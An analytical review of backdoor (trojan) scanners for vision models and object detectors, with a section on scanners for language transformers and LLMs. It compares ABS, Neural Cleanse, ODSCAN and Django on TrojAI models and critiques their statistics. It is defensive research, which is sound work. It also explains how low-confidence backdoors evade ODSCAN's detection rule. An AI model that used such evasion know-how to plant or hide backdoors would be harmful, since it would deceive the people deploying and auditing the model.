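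Ex-Ray, a filter that Reese and colleagues describe for image classifiers, tests more directly whether a patch is natural. It first finds the smallest set of internal neurons that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping their activations between images of the two classes also swaps the predictions. It then does the same for images with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch only imitates an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray discards it. The filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and ABS's by 17 to 41%. It seems well suited to Model 18, where the patch seems to hide exactly what distinguishes the two signs.

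### What TrojAI found about natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout the TrojAI programme. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojan" for a weakness that a model picks up in ordinary training and that an attacker could exploit like a planted one. To find candidates, they looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had judged trojaned. In Round 10, the first round with object detectors, 8 of the 72 clean models met this criterion.

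Many scanners misjudged the same eight detectors, which suggests a common cause but does not show that a small patch can fool those detectors, because some teams' scanners examined a model's weights without searching for a trigger. In some other rounds, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a network also learns from slightly altered images designed to mislead it. Yet TrojAI's test team tried to make its models robust to such images so that planted triggers would stand out.

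Reese and colleagues also measured natural patches directly, though on the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11, not detectors. They optimised patches against clean and trojaned models and repeated each attack from five random starting points. The small patches covered 5 to 15% of the sign, as the planted triggers did.

On trojaned models, the search sometimes found the backdoor by accident. Of the small patches that had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to that trigger's target class. After Reese and colleagues removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned models looked alike. None of the remaining small patches had an ASR above 80%, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

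Size again mattered. A patch 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image consistently fooled most models even in the background, probably because the classifier treated it as the main sign. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost never reached 10%, so a natural weakness shows up only after someone has searched for it.

If detectors have the same gap, recovering the trigger exactly would solve most of the problem, because a small patch that worked on well over 80% of images would nearly always come from a planted trigger. ODSCAN cannot set its threshold that high, since many of the patches it finds for real backdoors work on only 50 to 70% of images. Trigger specificity therefore causes false alarms as well as misses, because the scanner has to accept weaker patches as evidence.

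### Backdoors trained to be less confident

Mixed labels lower the backdoor's confidence, so the confidence condition gives an attacker another reason to train on them. The SSDs in Cheng et al. and Shen et al. have matching accuracies on clean images, so both groups probably tested this attack on the same models.

| Target class's share of the training label | Confidence with the true trigger | Confidence with ODSCAN's patch | ASR of ODSCAN's patch | Meets ODSCAN's stated rule | Django's score (alarm at 0.8) |
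|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 100% | yes | not reported |
| 0.8 | 0.854 | 0.731 | 100% | no | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.678 | 0.571 | 100% | no | 1.0 |
| 0.51 | 0.612 | 0.497 | 100% | no | 0.6 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that ODSCAN is robust against this attack, but their results support this only for the search, which found a patch that worked on every image in all four models. They do not report whether ODSCAN classified each model as trojaned or clean, and under their own rule it would pass all three low-confidence models as clean. For the last two, even the attacker's true trigger would not be enough to flag the model.

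The claim of robustness is based on a comparison with a clean model, but the patch for that model had an attack success rate of 0%, so it was an easy case. Natural patches that do fool clean models are harder to tell from planted triggers, and their average confidence was 0.8 in the five-patch comparison. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch the low-confidence backdoors, but most of those natural patches would also pass it.

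A better repair might use the patch's success rate. ODSCAN's patches worked on all images in the low-confidence models, while patches for clean models that passed the first threshold usually had success rates between 60 and 70%. A scanner could flag a model if its patch either worked almost always or combined a moderate success rate with high confidence. Cheng and colleagues did not test such a rule.

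Django's drop at 0.51 probably has a similar cause. In Django's best setting, a patch succeeds on an image only if the detector gives the target class a confidence of at least 0.5. If its patch for this model resembled ODSCAN's, with an average confidence just below 0.5, many images would fall below that threshold.

Evading Django in this way makes the backdoor less reliable, because a backdoor trained at a share of 0.51 often fails if the user ignores boxes with low confidence. Shen and colleagues found that it worked on only 4% of images with a cut-off of 0.8. Evading ODSCAN's stated rule weakens the backdoor much less. With a share of 0.8, the backdoor still worked on 98% of images at the same cut-off, and ODSCAN's patch for it had a confidence of only 0.731.

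### Unusual patterns and ordinary objects

An attacker could also choose a trigger that four straight cuts cannot outline. Cheng and colleagues trained SSDs with a hollow circle, an irregular polygon, a miniature traffic sign and, for comparison, a plain red triangle as triggers. ODSCAN recovered patches that closely resembled all four and worked on every image. The true triggers had confidences of 0.92 to 0.94. The recovered patches ranged from 0.835 for the hollow circle to 0.877 for the traffic sign, so all four narrowly met the rule.

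This test was easier than a real scan because Cheng and colleagues gave ODSCAN the true target class. Complicated triggers can also make the pre-selection of classes fail, which is how they explain why ODSCAN detected only 14 of 16 injection models in the TrojAI data.

In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker adds no pattern to the images and changes only the labels of those in which two ordinary objects appear together. For example, the detector might learn to label a traffic light as a bus whenever a certain sign is also in view, or to report a bus on an empty stretch of road. Among the 40 models of this kind, ODSCAN missed one, a Faster R-CNN with the misclassification effect, and raised no false alarms. Cheng and colleagues explain that it recovers a patch resembling the second object. Shen and colleagues observed the same with Django, which reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9 on five clean and five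 trojaned models.

A model can also learn such an association without any tampering. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs, trained on many images of schools with soccer fields and few of military bases with them. Someone could disguise a base from this classifier by building a soccer field on it. A scanner that recovered a patch resembling a soccer field would have found a real weakness, but only the training data could show whether someone had planted it, and the defender does not have that data.

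## Why was ABS never run on DETR, and how well does it work on convolutional detectors?

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) first looks for a neuron that a trigger might control, then searches for a patch that excites it, whereas Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel search for a patch without examining individual neurons. Liu, Lee et al. (2019) developed the method in *ABS* for convolutional networks, mostly image classifiers. Shen et al. and Cheng et al. later ran it on SSD and Faster R-CNN, but not on DETR.

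### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A neuron's activation is the number it passes to the next layer. Liu and colleagues argue that a network trained on poisoned data learns the trigger as a strong feature of the target class, and that one or a few inner neurons represent it. If so, a scanner could set off the backdoor by changing such a neuron's activation directly, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

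ABS runs the model on a clean image and records every activation. It then sets one neuron's activation to a series of other values x, holding the rest of its layer at the recorded values, and computes the remaining layers for each x. This gives a curve Zᵢ(x) for every label i, which shows how the label's score depends on that neuron.

In the paper's toy example, a network has two labels, plane and car. On a clean picture of a plane, neuron α has an activation of 20, its neighbour β has an activation of 0, and the score for "car" is 0.1. As ABS raises α's activation, the score for "car" peaks sharply at 1.2 when α is about 70, and the model predicts a car. Changing β produces no such peak. ABS therefore flags α and searches for a patch that raises its activation from 20 to 70. If the patch also makes the model classify other images as cars, ABS reports the model as trojaned.

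The curves have a simple shape because the networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each curve consists of straight segments joined at turning points. With invented weights, the peak for "car" could be

Z(x) = 0.1 + 0.22 · max(0, x − 65) − 0.44 · max(0, x − 70) + 0.22 · max(0, x − 75).

The score stays at 0.1 up to x = 65, rises to 1.2 at 70, and is back at 0.1 from 75 onwards. Computing every turning point exactly can be slow, because k layers of N neurons can produce on the order of Nᵏ turning points. The exact version took hours on a complex network, so ABS samples the curve instead. Samples at 20, 40, 60 and 80 would all be 0.1 and miss the peak. To reduce this risk, ABS uses different sampling points for different labels and adds more wherever three neighbouring points for any label are not in a straight line.

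For each neuron and label, ABS then measures how far the score rises from its recorded value to the top of the curve, and keeps the smallest rise over all images from other classes. It ranks the neurons by the gap between their best and second-best labels. Suppose one neuron raises "car" by at least 1.1 on every image and "plane" by at least 0.1, while another raises "deer" by at least 1.5 and "horse" by at least 1.4. The first neuron has a gap of 1.0. The second has a gap of only 0.1, probably because it represents something that deer and horses share. ABS keeps the ten neurons with the largest gaps.

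A tall peak is not proof of a backdoor, since no real image may be able to push the neuron that far. In one trojaned digit classifier, a harmless neuron and a compromised one had similar curves. Across all images, including poisoned ones, the harmless neuron never exceeded 1.8, while the compromised one reached 10.4. ABS therefore tests each suspect with a patch search that minimises

w₁ · (change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the suspect) + w₃ · (size of the mask),

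where the three weights balance the terms. The final score is the ASR of the recovered patch on clean images that the search did not use.

### What ABS assumes about the backdoor

Liu and colleagues state that ABS relies on two assumptions. The trigger must work on almost any image, whatever its class, and raising a single neuron's activation must be enough to produce the target label.

They tested the second assumption by training models to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still detected these models, but it had to check 40 suspect neurons instead of 10.

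The first assumption matters more for detectors, because their backdoors usually act on one victim class. Liu and colleagues tested a similar case by planting ten triggers in a ten-class classifier of small photographs, each moving one class to the next. ABS recovered nine. But on a clean model it also found a patch resembling antlers that made the model classify every test image from one class as a deer. A patch that has to fool only one class is easier to find by accident, and they report more false alarms for this kind of backdoor.

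### The original test, including three detectors

Liu and colleagues scanned 177 trojaned and 144 clean models across seven network architectures, and they usually gave ABS one clean image per class. For almost all trojaned models, the recovered trigger worked on at least 90% of the held-out images. The highest rate for a clean model was 80%, again because of antlers.

The detection rates reported for ABS and Neural Cleanse are not directly comparable. The rate for ABS, often 98 to 100%, is the average attack success rate (ASR) of the triggers it recovered, whereas the rate for Neural Cleanse is the share of trojaned models it detected. The gap between ABS's scores on trojaned and clean models is still real.

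Three of the trojaned models were Fast R-CNN object detectors trained on four classes of US traffic signs. Faster R-CNN later adopted Fast R-CNN's classifier. The triggers ABS recovered had an ASR of 97% for a yellow square, 98% for a flower and 77% for a bomb, compared with 5% on a clean detector. Liu and colleagues attribute the 77% to the greater difficulty of recovering triggers from detectors. ABS can therefore work on a convolutional detector, but one clean model is too few to judge how often it raises false alarms.

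### Why the DETR results are missing

Shen and colleagues say they did not evaluate ABS on DETR because the original version of ABS was made for convolutional networks, not transformers. Cheng and colleagues give the same reason and call ABS "not applicable" to DETR. Both groups put a dash in the table instead of a result. Neither reports an attempt that crashed, ran out of time or gave poor results, so the dash is not evidence that ABS fails on DETR.

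The two explanations are also not independent, because the papers share most of their authors, including Yingqi Liu, the first author of the ABS paper. He was well placed to judge what his scanner could handle, but no published experiment supports that judgement.

### What a version for DETR would have to redefine

Neither group explains which part of a transformer causes the difficulty. The obstacles described here come from analyzing how the two designs work and have not been tested.

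In a convolutional layer, a neuron is the response of one filter at one place in the image. DETR's encoder receives the feature map as a sequence of tokens, one for each cell. A 640 × 480 image gives 20 × 15 = 300 tokens, each a list of numbers. A scanner could stimulate one number in one token, but it might then miss a trigger elsewhere. It could instead raise the number at the same position in all 300 tokens, but that is a much larger change than a small trigger would cause. The closest equivalent to a classifier's neuron is probably a unit in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and use ReLU.

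Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted mixture of all tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens. Raising one number in a token therefore changes both what that token contributes and how much weight it gets in the other tokens' mixtures. The curve no longer consists of straight segments, so the exact calculation fails. Sampling can still work, because it mainly needs the curve to be continuous, and attention is continuous. But it is hard to know when to stop sampling, because ABS stops once the curves have become straight lines.

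Transformers repeatedly normalise each token by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Take a token with four numbers, (x, 1, 0, −1). After normalisation, the first number is 1.73 whether x is 20 or 70, so the stimulus that exposed the backdoor in the toy example would barely change it. The stimulus would instead squeeze the other three numbers together, reducing the distance between the second and fourth from 0.23 to 0.07. This undermines ABS's approach of changing one neuron while holding its neighbours constant. Convolutional networks often normalise too, but at test time they generally use constants fixed during training, which the stimulus does not change. A transformer version of ABS could limit x to values that occur on real images, or stimulate the token after normalisation.

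DETR's output format complicates ABS, but it cannot be the decisive obstacle, because both groups ran ABS on SSD, which has far more candidate boxes. A classifier has one score per label, while DETR has one per label for each of its 100 queries. ABS would need a rule for combining these scores, such as taking the highest target-class score among the queries near an object. For evasion, it would have to track the background score of the query that reports the object.

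### Could ABS stimulate DETR's convolutional backbone?

DETR's backbone is an ordinary convolutional ResNet. Liu and colleagues had already extended ABS to the additions that ResNets use to combine layers, and tested it on a 110-layer ResNet. A scanner could stimulate a neuron in DETR's backbone, run the transformer on the altered feature map, and record each query's class scores. The sampled version of ABS treats everything after the stimulated layer as a function to run repeatedly, so it would not need a new derivation for attention.

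This makes "not applicable" too strong for the whole model. Whether the scan would find a backdoor depends on where training stores it. The backbone has to pass on some information about the trigger, because the transformer receives the image only through it. But that information could be ordinary features, such as a colour and a corner, spread over several neurons. If only the transformer has learned to link their combination to "giraffe", raising any one neuron's activation might have little effect.

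As a first test, a researcher could run the sampled version of ABS on the backbone and feed-forward layers of the trojaned DETRs in TrojAI's round 13, then stamp the known triggers on clean images to see which neurons in those layers respond. If no single neuron both responds to the trigger and raises the target class, the one-neuron assumption fails on DETR. If some neurons do both but ABS ranks them low, the problem is its selection rule.

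### ABS on SSD and Faster R-CNN

ABS often performed little better than chance on the convolutional detectors where both groups ran it. The counts below are calculated from Cheng and colleagues' percentages, and the last column comes from Shen and colleagues.

| Dataset and detector | Trojaned models caught (Cheng) | Clean models flagged (Cheng) | ROC-AUC (Shen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, SSD | 11 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0.71 |
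| Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 6 of 12 | 5 of 16 | 0.54 |
| COCO, SSD | 5 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 0.56 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 9 of 36 | 1 of 36 | not tested |
| DOTA, SSD | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 0.50 |
| DOTA, Faster R-CNN | 1 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 0.875 |

In total, Cheng and colleagues' version of ABS caught 39 of 114 trojaned models (34%) and flagged 17 of 120 clean ones. Its overall accuracy was 60.7%, within the 56 to 62% range of the other three adapted scanners, although their totals include DETR.

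The best result in the table, Shen and colleagues' ROC-AUC of 0.875 for Faster R-CNN on DOTA, is also the least stable. They had only eight trojaned DOTA models, split between two detector designs. Cheng and colleagues' version of ABS caught one trojaned model in seven for Faster R-CNN on DOTA. Their tests also included injection and localization backdoors, which may explain part of the difference.

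ABS's scores did little to separate trojaned from clean SSD models on COCO. ABS flagged 97% of the trojaned models in Shen and colleagues' test, but almost half of the models it flagged were clean. In Cheng and colleagues' test, it flagged only 6 of 72 models. Both groups chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on their test models. When trojaned and clean models have similar scores, a threshold that flags nearly all models can be about as accurate as one that flags almost none.

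Neither paper investigates why ABS did so much worse than in 2019. One likely cause is that ABS records only the smallest rise a neuron causes in a class's score across all images. Suppose a neuron raises the "giraffe" score by 8 on pictures of pizza, the victim class, but by only 0.2 on pictures of buses. ABS records 0.2 and may never test the neuron. The same problem would occur in any detector whose backdoor acts on one class, with or without a transformer.

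The new loss may also have hurt ABS's performance. The patch search in the original ABS paper uses only neurons and mask size, so it has no boxes to average over. Both groups adapted ABS to optimise over many boxes at once, which exposes it to loss misalignment. Scanning the same detectors with the original neuron loss would show how much the new loss reduced performance.

ABS also classifies a model by the attack success rate (ASR) of the recovered patch, but natural adversarial patches can have a high ASR on clean detectors. The four-class detectors from 2019 had few pairs of similar classes, whereas COCO has 80 classes and the traffic-sign models have up to 128.

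Cheng and colleagues find that ABS performs slightly better than Neural Cleanse and Pixel. They attribute this to ABS's square starting patch, which suits patch-shaped triggers, rather than to its analysis of neurons.

### Why ABS was fast anyway

ABS took between 273 and 1,127 seconds per detector in Shen and colleagues' tests. The stimulation step saves time because each run of the remaining layers gives the scores for all labels at once, which shows the target class for a suspicious neuron. ABS then needs a patch search only for its ten leading candidates, not for every pair of classes.

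Adding classes therefore barely slows ABS. On SSD, Cheng and colleagues found that ABS took no longer for COCO than for traffic signs, while Neural Cleanse's time rose almost fifteenfold. But ABS never searches for the true trigger if stimulation points to the wrong classes.

ABS's running time depends more on the number of neurons. On a face classifier with 2,622 classes, the original version took 18,300 seconds (about five hours), of which 18,000 were spent stimulating neurons. Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

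Reese and colleagues list ABS among the scanners that took an average of 50 hours on object detectors. This appears to be a mistake, since Cheng and colleagues measured an average of 0.14 hours, or about eight minutes, for ABS.

### Do transformers resist trigger inversion?

Other trigger inversion methods work on DETR. Django and ODSCAN both search for patches by sending gradients through its attention layers, and both detect most of the trojaned DETRs in their tests. Neither needs to identify a responsible neuron, so the obstacles to ABS do not affect them in the same way.

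TrojAI's language rounds provide broader evidence, because their models were transformers. The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in several rounds.

| Task | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text, two rounds | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Finding names in a text | 0.92 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.92 |

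Inversion did at least as well on these transformers as on the image classifiers, even though words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. PICCOLO, a scanner from the Purdue team, gets around this by replacing a trial word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust gradually. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most probable words. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

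The name-finding task is closer to object detection than the other language tasks are, because the model labels every word, producing many outputs for one text. But a sentence has far fewer words than SSD has boxes, and we cannot infer from the language results how well a scanner would handle overlapping boxes or a trigger whose position matters.

Results on large language models suggest that the form of the output matters more to trigger inversion than attention does. DBS, another Purdue method, gradually forces a mixture of words towards a single word, and outperformed four other methods on 1,584 transformers from the earlier language rounds. On 125 large language models, adapted versions of DBS and four other search methods reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger, reached 0.98. Both sets of models are transformers,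 but the larger ones can produce text of any length, so the defender has far more possible targets to search.

TIJO, a method from the SRI International team, comes closer to handling DETR's mixture of components. It scans models that answer questions about images, with backdoors that need one trigger in the image and another in the text. These models extract image features with an object detector that is separate from the part that combines image and text, so TIJO searches for the visual trigger among the features of the detector's boxes rather than the pixels. It raised the ROC-AUC on these backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92. A scanner for DETR could similarly search for a change in the backbone's feature map, but it would still have to check that a small patch in the image can produce that change.

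### Looking at attention instead of neurons

A model's attention may reveal a backdoor. The SRI team studied trojaned versions of BERT, a language transformer, and found that a trigger word draws the model's attention to itself regardless of the surrounding text. The team proposes using this shift to tell trojaned models from clean ones. But the shift appears when the model reads text containing the trigger, so a defender with a newly downloaded model would first need a candidate trigger, perhaps from an inversion method.

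*DetectViT* (2026) describes a similar effect in vision transformers, which divide their attention among several parallel "heads". A trigger can make the heads concentrate on the same part of the image, or make some far more focused than others. *DetectViT* measures both patterns to flag suspicious images while a model is in use. It needs no training data and adds little computation, because the model calculates its attention weights anyway. But like the SRI finding, it requires an input that contains the trigger, so it does not replace a scanner.

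*EntropyScan* (2026) classifies whole models as trojaned or clean. It works on large vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text, and measures how widely they spread their attention over an image. Tested on 96 trojaned and 96 clean models, it detected 97.3% of the trojaned ones with no false positives. This is strong evidence that a backdoor can leave a trace in a transformer's attention. However, these models do not draw boxes. DETR's object queries also divide their attention between different objects even without a trigger, so an attention-based scanner for DETR would have to distinguish this normal specialisation from the effect of a backdoor.

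## What do the accuracy gaps between SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR show?

All three designs can be compared only on TrojAI's synthetic traffic signs. NIST built no DETR models for DOTA's aerial photographs because their training was unstable, and the COCO models from round 10 are all SSDs or Faster R-CNNs. All DETR results in the Django and ODSCAN tests therefore come from the traffic-sign dataset.

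Shen and colleagues measured the following ROC-AUCs on these models. The three adapted scanners used Django's short list of class pairs.

| Scanner | SSD | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.664 | 0.695 | 0.531 |
| Tabor | 0.673 | 0.682 | 0.760 |
| Pixel | 0.708 | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Django | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.916 |

DETR is the hardest design for Neural Cleanse and Pixel but the easiest for Tabor. In Cheng and colleagues' main comparison, ODSCAN correctly classified 84% of the SSDs, 89% of the Faster R-CNNs and 100% of the DETRs, compared with 59%, 61% and 61% for Neural Cleanse. The samples are too small to conclude that transformers are hard for some older scanners and easy for ODSCAN.

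### How many models lie behind each score

Shen and colleagues scanned 72 traffic-sign detectors, 48 clean and 24 trojaned. Splitting these equally among the three designs gives 16 clean and 8 trojaned models each, and the reported precision and recall mostly fit this split. Recall is the share of trojaned models that a scanner flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are trojaned. On DETR, Neural Cleanse had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3478, so it flagged all 8 trojaned models and 23 of the 24 models altogether (8 ÷ 0.3478 = 23).

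Django identified all 8 trojaned SSDs with two false alarms, 6 of 8 trojaned Faster R-CNNs with one false alarm, and 7 of 8 trojaned DETRs with one false alarm. Out of 24 models of each design, it classified 22 SSDs, 21 Faster R-CNNs and 22 DETRs correctly, so the largest gap between designs is one model.

The ROC-AUC gaps are just as small. Eight trojaned and 16 clean models form 128 pairs, and Django's gap of 0.041 between Faster R-CNN and the other two designs equals about five of them. One trojaned model ranked below five more clean ones would produce it. Neural Cleanse's larger gap between Faster R-CNN and DETR equals 21 pairs, which two badly ranked trojaned models could produce. With this many models, a standard formula for ROC-AUC sampling error gives a margin of roughly ±0.15 for a score of 0.9 and ±0.25 for a score of 0.6.

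Some of the published figures are impossible with 8 trojaned models. Neural Cleanse's recall on SSD is 0.9375, which is 15 out of 16 and would be 7.5 out of 8. ABS's precision and recall on Faster R-CNN also require 16 trojaned models. The columns of the comparison may therefore be based on different sets of object detectors. If so, part of the accuracy gap between two designs could come from testing different models.

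Cheng and colleagues' percentages convert cleanly into counts. Each cell gives the trojaned models caught, followed by the clean models flagged.

| Scanner | SSD (16 trojaned, 16 clean) | Faster R-CNN (12 trojaned, 16 clean) | DETR (15 trojaned, 16 clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9 and 6 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Tabor | 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Pixel | 7 and 5 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
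| ODSCAN | 14 and 3 | 11 and 2 | 15 and 0 |

### How much of ODSCAN's gap could be chance?

A perfect score on 15 models does not mean that a scanner would catch every trojaned DETR. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with a count. For k successes in n trials, its limits are

(k + z²/2 ± z · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

| Detector | Trojaned models detected | 95% interval | Clean models flagged | 95% interval |
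|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 14 of 16 | 64 to 97% | 3 of 16 | 7 to 43% |
| Faster R-CNN | 11 of 12 | 65 to 99% | 2 of 16 | 3 to 36% |
| DETR | 15 of 15 | 80 to 100% | 0 of 16 | 0 to 19% |

The intervals overlap heavily. A true detection rate of 90% on all three designs would fit these results comfortably.

Counting both kinds of error strengthens the evidence for a difference somewhat. ODSCAN made five errors on 32 SSDs and none on 31 DETRs. If the design made no difference and five errors fell at random among these 63 detectors, all five would land on the same design about 5% of the time. That is borderline evidence, and it comes from the widest of the three gaps, chosen after the results were known. There is no sign of a difference between SSD and Faster R-CNN, which had five errors on 32 models and three on 28.

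The evidence that ODSCAN beats Neural Cleanse on these DETRs is much stronger than the evidence that DETRs are easier to scan than SSDs, because both scanners examined the same detectors. Neural Cleanse misjudged 12 DETRs that ODSCAN classified correctly, and ODSCAN misjudged none. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either scanner, the chance of all 12 favouring the same one would be about 1 in 2,000.

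### What a tuned threshold does to a weak scanner

Both groups chose the thresholds for the adapted scanners on the test models. With so few models, this makes even a useless scanner look slightly informative. The fifth row of this table shows the average accuracy of a scanner that scores models at random. The average covers all possible rankings, with the threshold chosen to give the highest accuracy for each one.

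| Accuracy on traffic signs | SSD | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Tabor | 56% | 61% | 58% |
| Pixel | 56% | 64% | 55% |
| ODSCAN | 84% | 89% | 100% |
| Random scores with the best threshold | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| Every model labelled clean | 50% | 57% | 52% |

If each design has its own threshold, the adapted scanners do about as well as random scores on all three designs. Cheng and colleagues say only that they searched for the best threshold for each method, and random scores would benefit less from a single threshold for all datasets. Either way, Neural Cleanse's rise in accuracy from 59% to 61% is no reason to think it works better on DETR. Accuracy rises from SSD to Faster R-CNN partly because fewer of the Faster R-CNN models are trojaned, so a scanner that flags nothing is right more often.

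Neural Cleanse made different kinds of errors in the two studies. Shen and colleagues' version flagged 23 of 24 DETRs, while Cheng and colleagues' flagged 5 of 31. ABS's results on COCO differ between the studies in the same way, which is typical of a scanner whose scores barely separate trojaned from clean models.

Shen and colleagues say they chose thresholds to maximise accuracy, but Neural Cleanse's result on DETR does not match this. It flags 23 of 24 models and classifies 9 correctly, whereas flagging none would classify 16 correctly. Its ROC-AUC of 0.531, which needs no threshold, is a better guide to its performance on DETR than its perfect recall.

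ODSCAN's own ROC-AUC has a different limitation. ODSCAN gives only a yes-or-no answer, so Cheng and colleagues assigned a score of 0.95 to every "trojaned" verdict and 0.05 to every "clean" one. With only two scores, the formula reduces to

ROC-AUC = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) ÷ 2.

For SSD this is (0.875 + 1 − 0.1875) ÷ 2 = 0.844, which matches the published figure and adds no information beyond the two rates. Django's 0.916 on SSD does not show that it is a better scanner for SSDs than ODSCAN, at 0.844, because graded scores can raise this figure by ranking a missed model above most clean ones, which ODSCAN's yes-or-no output cannot do.

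### The detectors differ in more than their design

NIST did not train the same backdoor into an SSD, a Faster R-CNN and a DETR. According to Shen and colleagues, the settings varied widely across the TrojAI models that they used:

- The traffic-sign models had between 2 and 128 classes.
- The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 0.1% to 8%.
- Triggers measured from 1 by 1 to 22 by 22 pixels.
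- Training lasted between 6 and 100 epochs, with learning rates that differed by a factor of several thousand.

Random assignment balances such differences in a large sample, but not reliably in groups of eight. If half of all triggers were hard to recover, two designs with eight trojaned models each would differ by three or more hard triggers about one time in five. No two of Django's detection counts differ by that much.

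The type of attack matters too. Two of the models that ODSCAN missed had injection backdoors. Round 10 had no injection attacks, so both came from round 13, where ODSCAN missed only four or five models in total (the counts by attack type include one more miss than the counts by model design). None of the missed models was a DETR. If few of the DETR models happened to have injection backdoors, that could explain much of ODSCAN's perfect record on them.

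DETR was left out of DOTA because its training was unstable, so the traffic-sign DETRs may also differ from the other detectors in how well they learned the task or the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues report that the trojaned TrojAI models had an attack success rate above 90%, and both papers summarise accuracy on clean images over all models together. A breakdown by detector design would show whether DETR's backdoors were unusually strong.

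Django's one-hour time limit could have lowered its score on Faster R-CNN, even if the triggers there are no harder to recover. Its scans of Faster R-CNN took more than half an hour on average, so some may have reached the limit, while scans of DETR took about four minutes.

Results on the other datasets also weaken the idea that DETR is special. ODSCAN correctly classified all 72 Faster R-CNNs trained on COCO, more than twice as many models as in the DETR group. Its accuracy on SSD was 84% on traffic signs and 94% on COCO. This difference of about 10 percentage points between datasets is as large as the difference between Faster R-CNN and DETR on traffic signs.

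Even if the two studies agreed, that would not be independent confirmation, because the same research group wrote both papers and used the same TrojAI rounds. Each study includes 48 clean traffic-sign models, probably the same ones. Cheng and colleagues also used models from round 13 to illustrate and test ODSCAN's components, so ODSCAN's success on that round could partly reflect choices that suit those models.

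### What an independent group found

Wang and colleagues ran ODSCAN on detectors they had trained themselves, and their results on BadDet's global misclassification attack conflict with Cheng and colleagues'. Cheng and colleagues detected all 10 of their trojaned Faster R-CNNs, while Wang and colleagues detected none of their 36. Half of the 36 were trained on COCO and half on VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes.

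Both tests used an attack and a detector design with the same names, so something else must explain the change from 100% to 0%. Wang and colleagues varied the trigger's pattern, size and position, and kept only attacks that reduced the detector's mAP on triggered images to below 0.05. They used photographs, while Cheng and colleagues used synthetic signs. The two groups may also have run the scanner differently. Wang and colleagues write that ODSCAN restricts triggers to a single colour, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe a search over the colours of individual pixels and show a recovered miniature traffic sign. Running one group's code on the other's models would help distinguish between these explanations.

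Wang and colleagues also tested DETR, a newer single-stage detector called YOLOv8, and three more BadDet attacks. This added 18 combinations of attack and detector design on VOC, with 360 models. ODSCAN's mean ROC-AUC over these combinations was 0.58, and their own scanner, DistScan, scored higher than ODSCAN on every one. So ODSCAN must have scored below a perfect 1.0 on DETR under every attack.

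The additional test covers 18 combinations of attack and design, with six attacks on DETR, six on YOLOv8 and the three new ones on each of the two original designs. As a rough estimate, if ODSCAN scored 0.5, the level of chance, on the 12 combinations without DETR, its mean on DETR would have to be about 0.74 to give the overall mean of 0.58. The DETR mean would be higher only if ODSCAN did worse than chance on the other combinations. Wang and colleagues have a competing scanner to promote, but their results give little support for the idea that DETR is generally easy for ODSCAN.

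Wang and colleagues' tests of DistScan show that an accuracy gap between detector designs can come from the scanner itself. DistScan compares the classes that a detector predicts on clean images with those in its training data. On VOC, it was 100% accurate on YOLOv5 and 68% on Faster R-CNN when they used whole images. When they used cropped pictures of single objects on the same detectors, it was 89% accurate on YOLOv5 and 96% on Faster R-CNN. They attribute this reversal to training, because Faster R-CNN's classifier learns from regions around objects and YOLOv5 learns from full images. Trigger inversion involves similar choices, such as which boxes enter the loss and how large the patch is, and the best choice may differ between designs.

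### Do fewer boxes make a detector easier to scan?

Of the three adapted scanners in Shen and colleagues' test, only Tabor did best on DETR. Neural Cleanse and Pixel had their lowest scores there. These scanners average over candidate boxes, and DETR has far fewer boxes than SSD, so all three should have done best on DETR if the number of boxes were the main obstacle.

ODSCAN made the fewest errors on DETR and the most on SSD, which is the expected order. But ODSCAN selects boxes during the search, so the number of boxes should affect it less than it affects the adapted scanners. Django, which also weights boxes, scored the same on SSD and DETR.

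Misclassification and evasion depend on how many of the boxes near the victim respond to the trigger, so the total number of boxes may also be the wrong quantity to compare. The number of nearby boxes that respond is still unknown for Faster R-CNN and DETR.

### Does two-stage training hide the backdoor?

Shen and colleagues suggested that two-stage training may be why Django needs more class pairs on Faster R-CNN. If this training also weakens the signal that guides a trigger search, Faster R-CNN should be the hardest design to scan. Django's results fit this prediction. Its lowest traffic-sign score is on Faster R-CNN, and on DOTA it scores 0.916 on Faster R-CNN and 1.0 on SSD.

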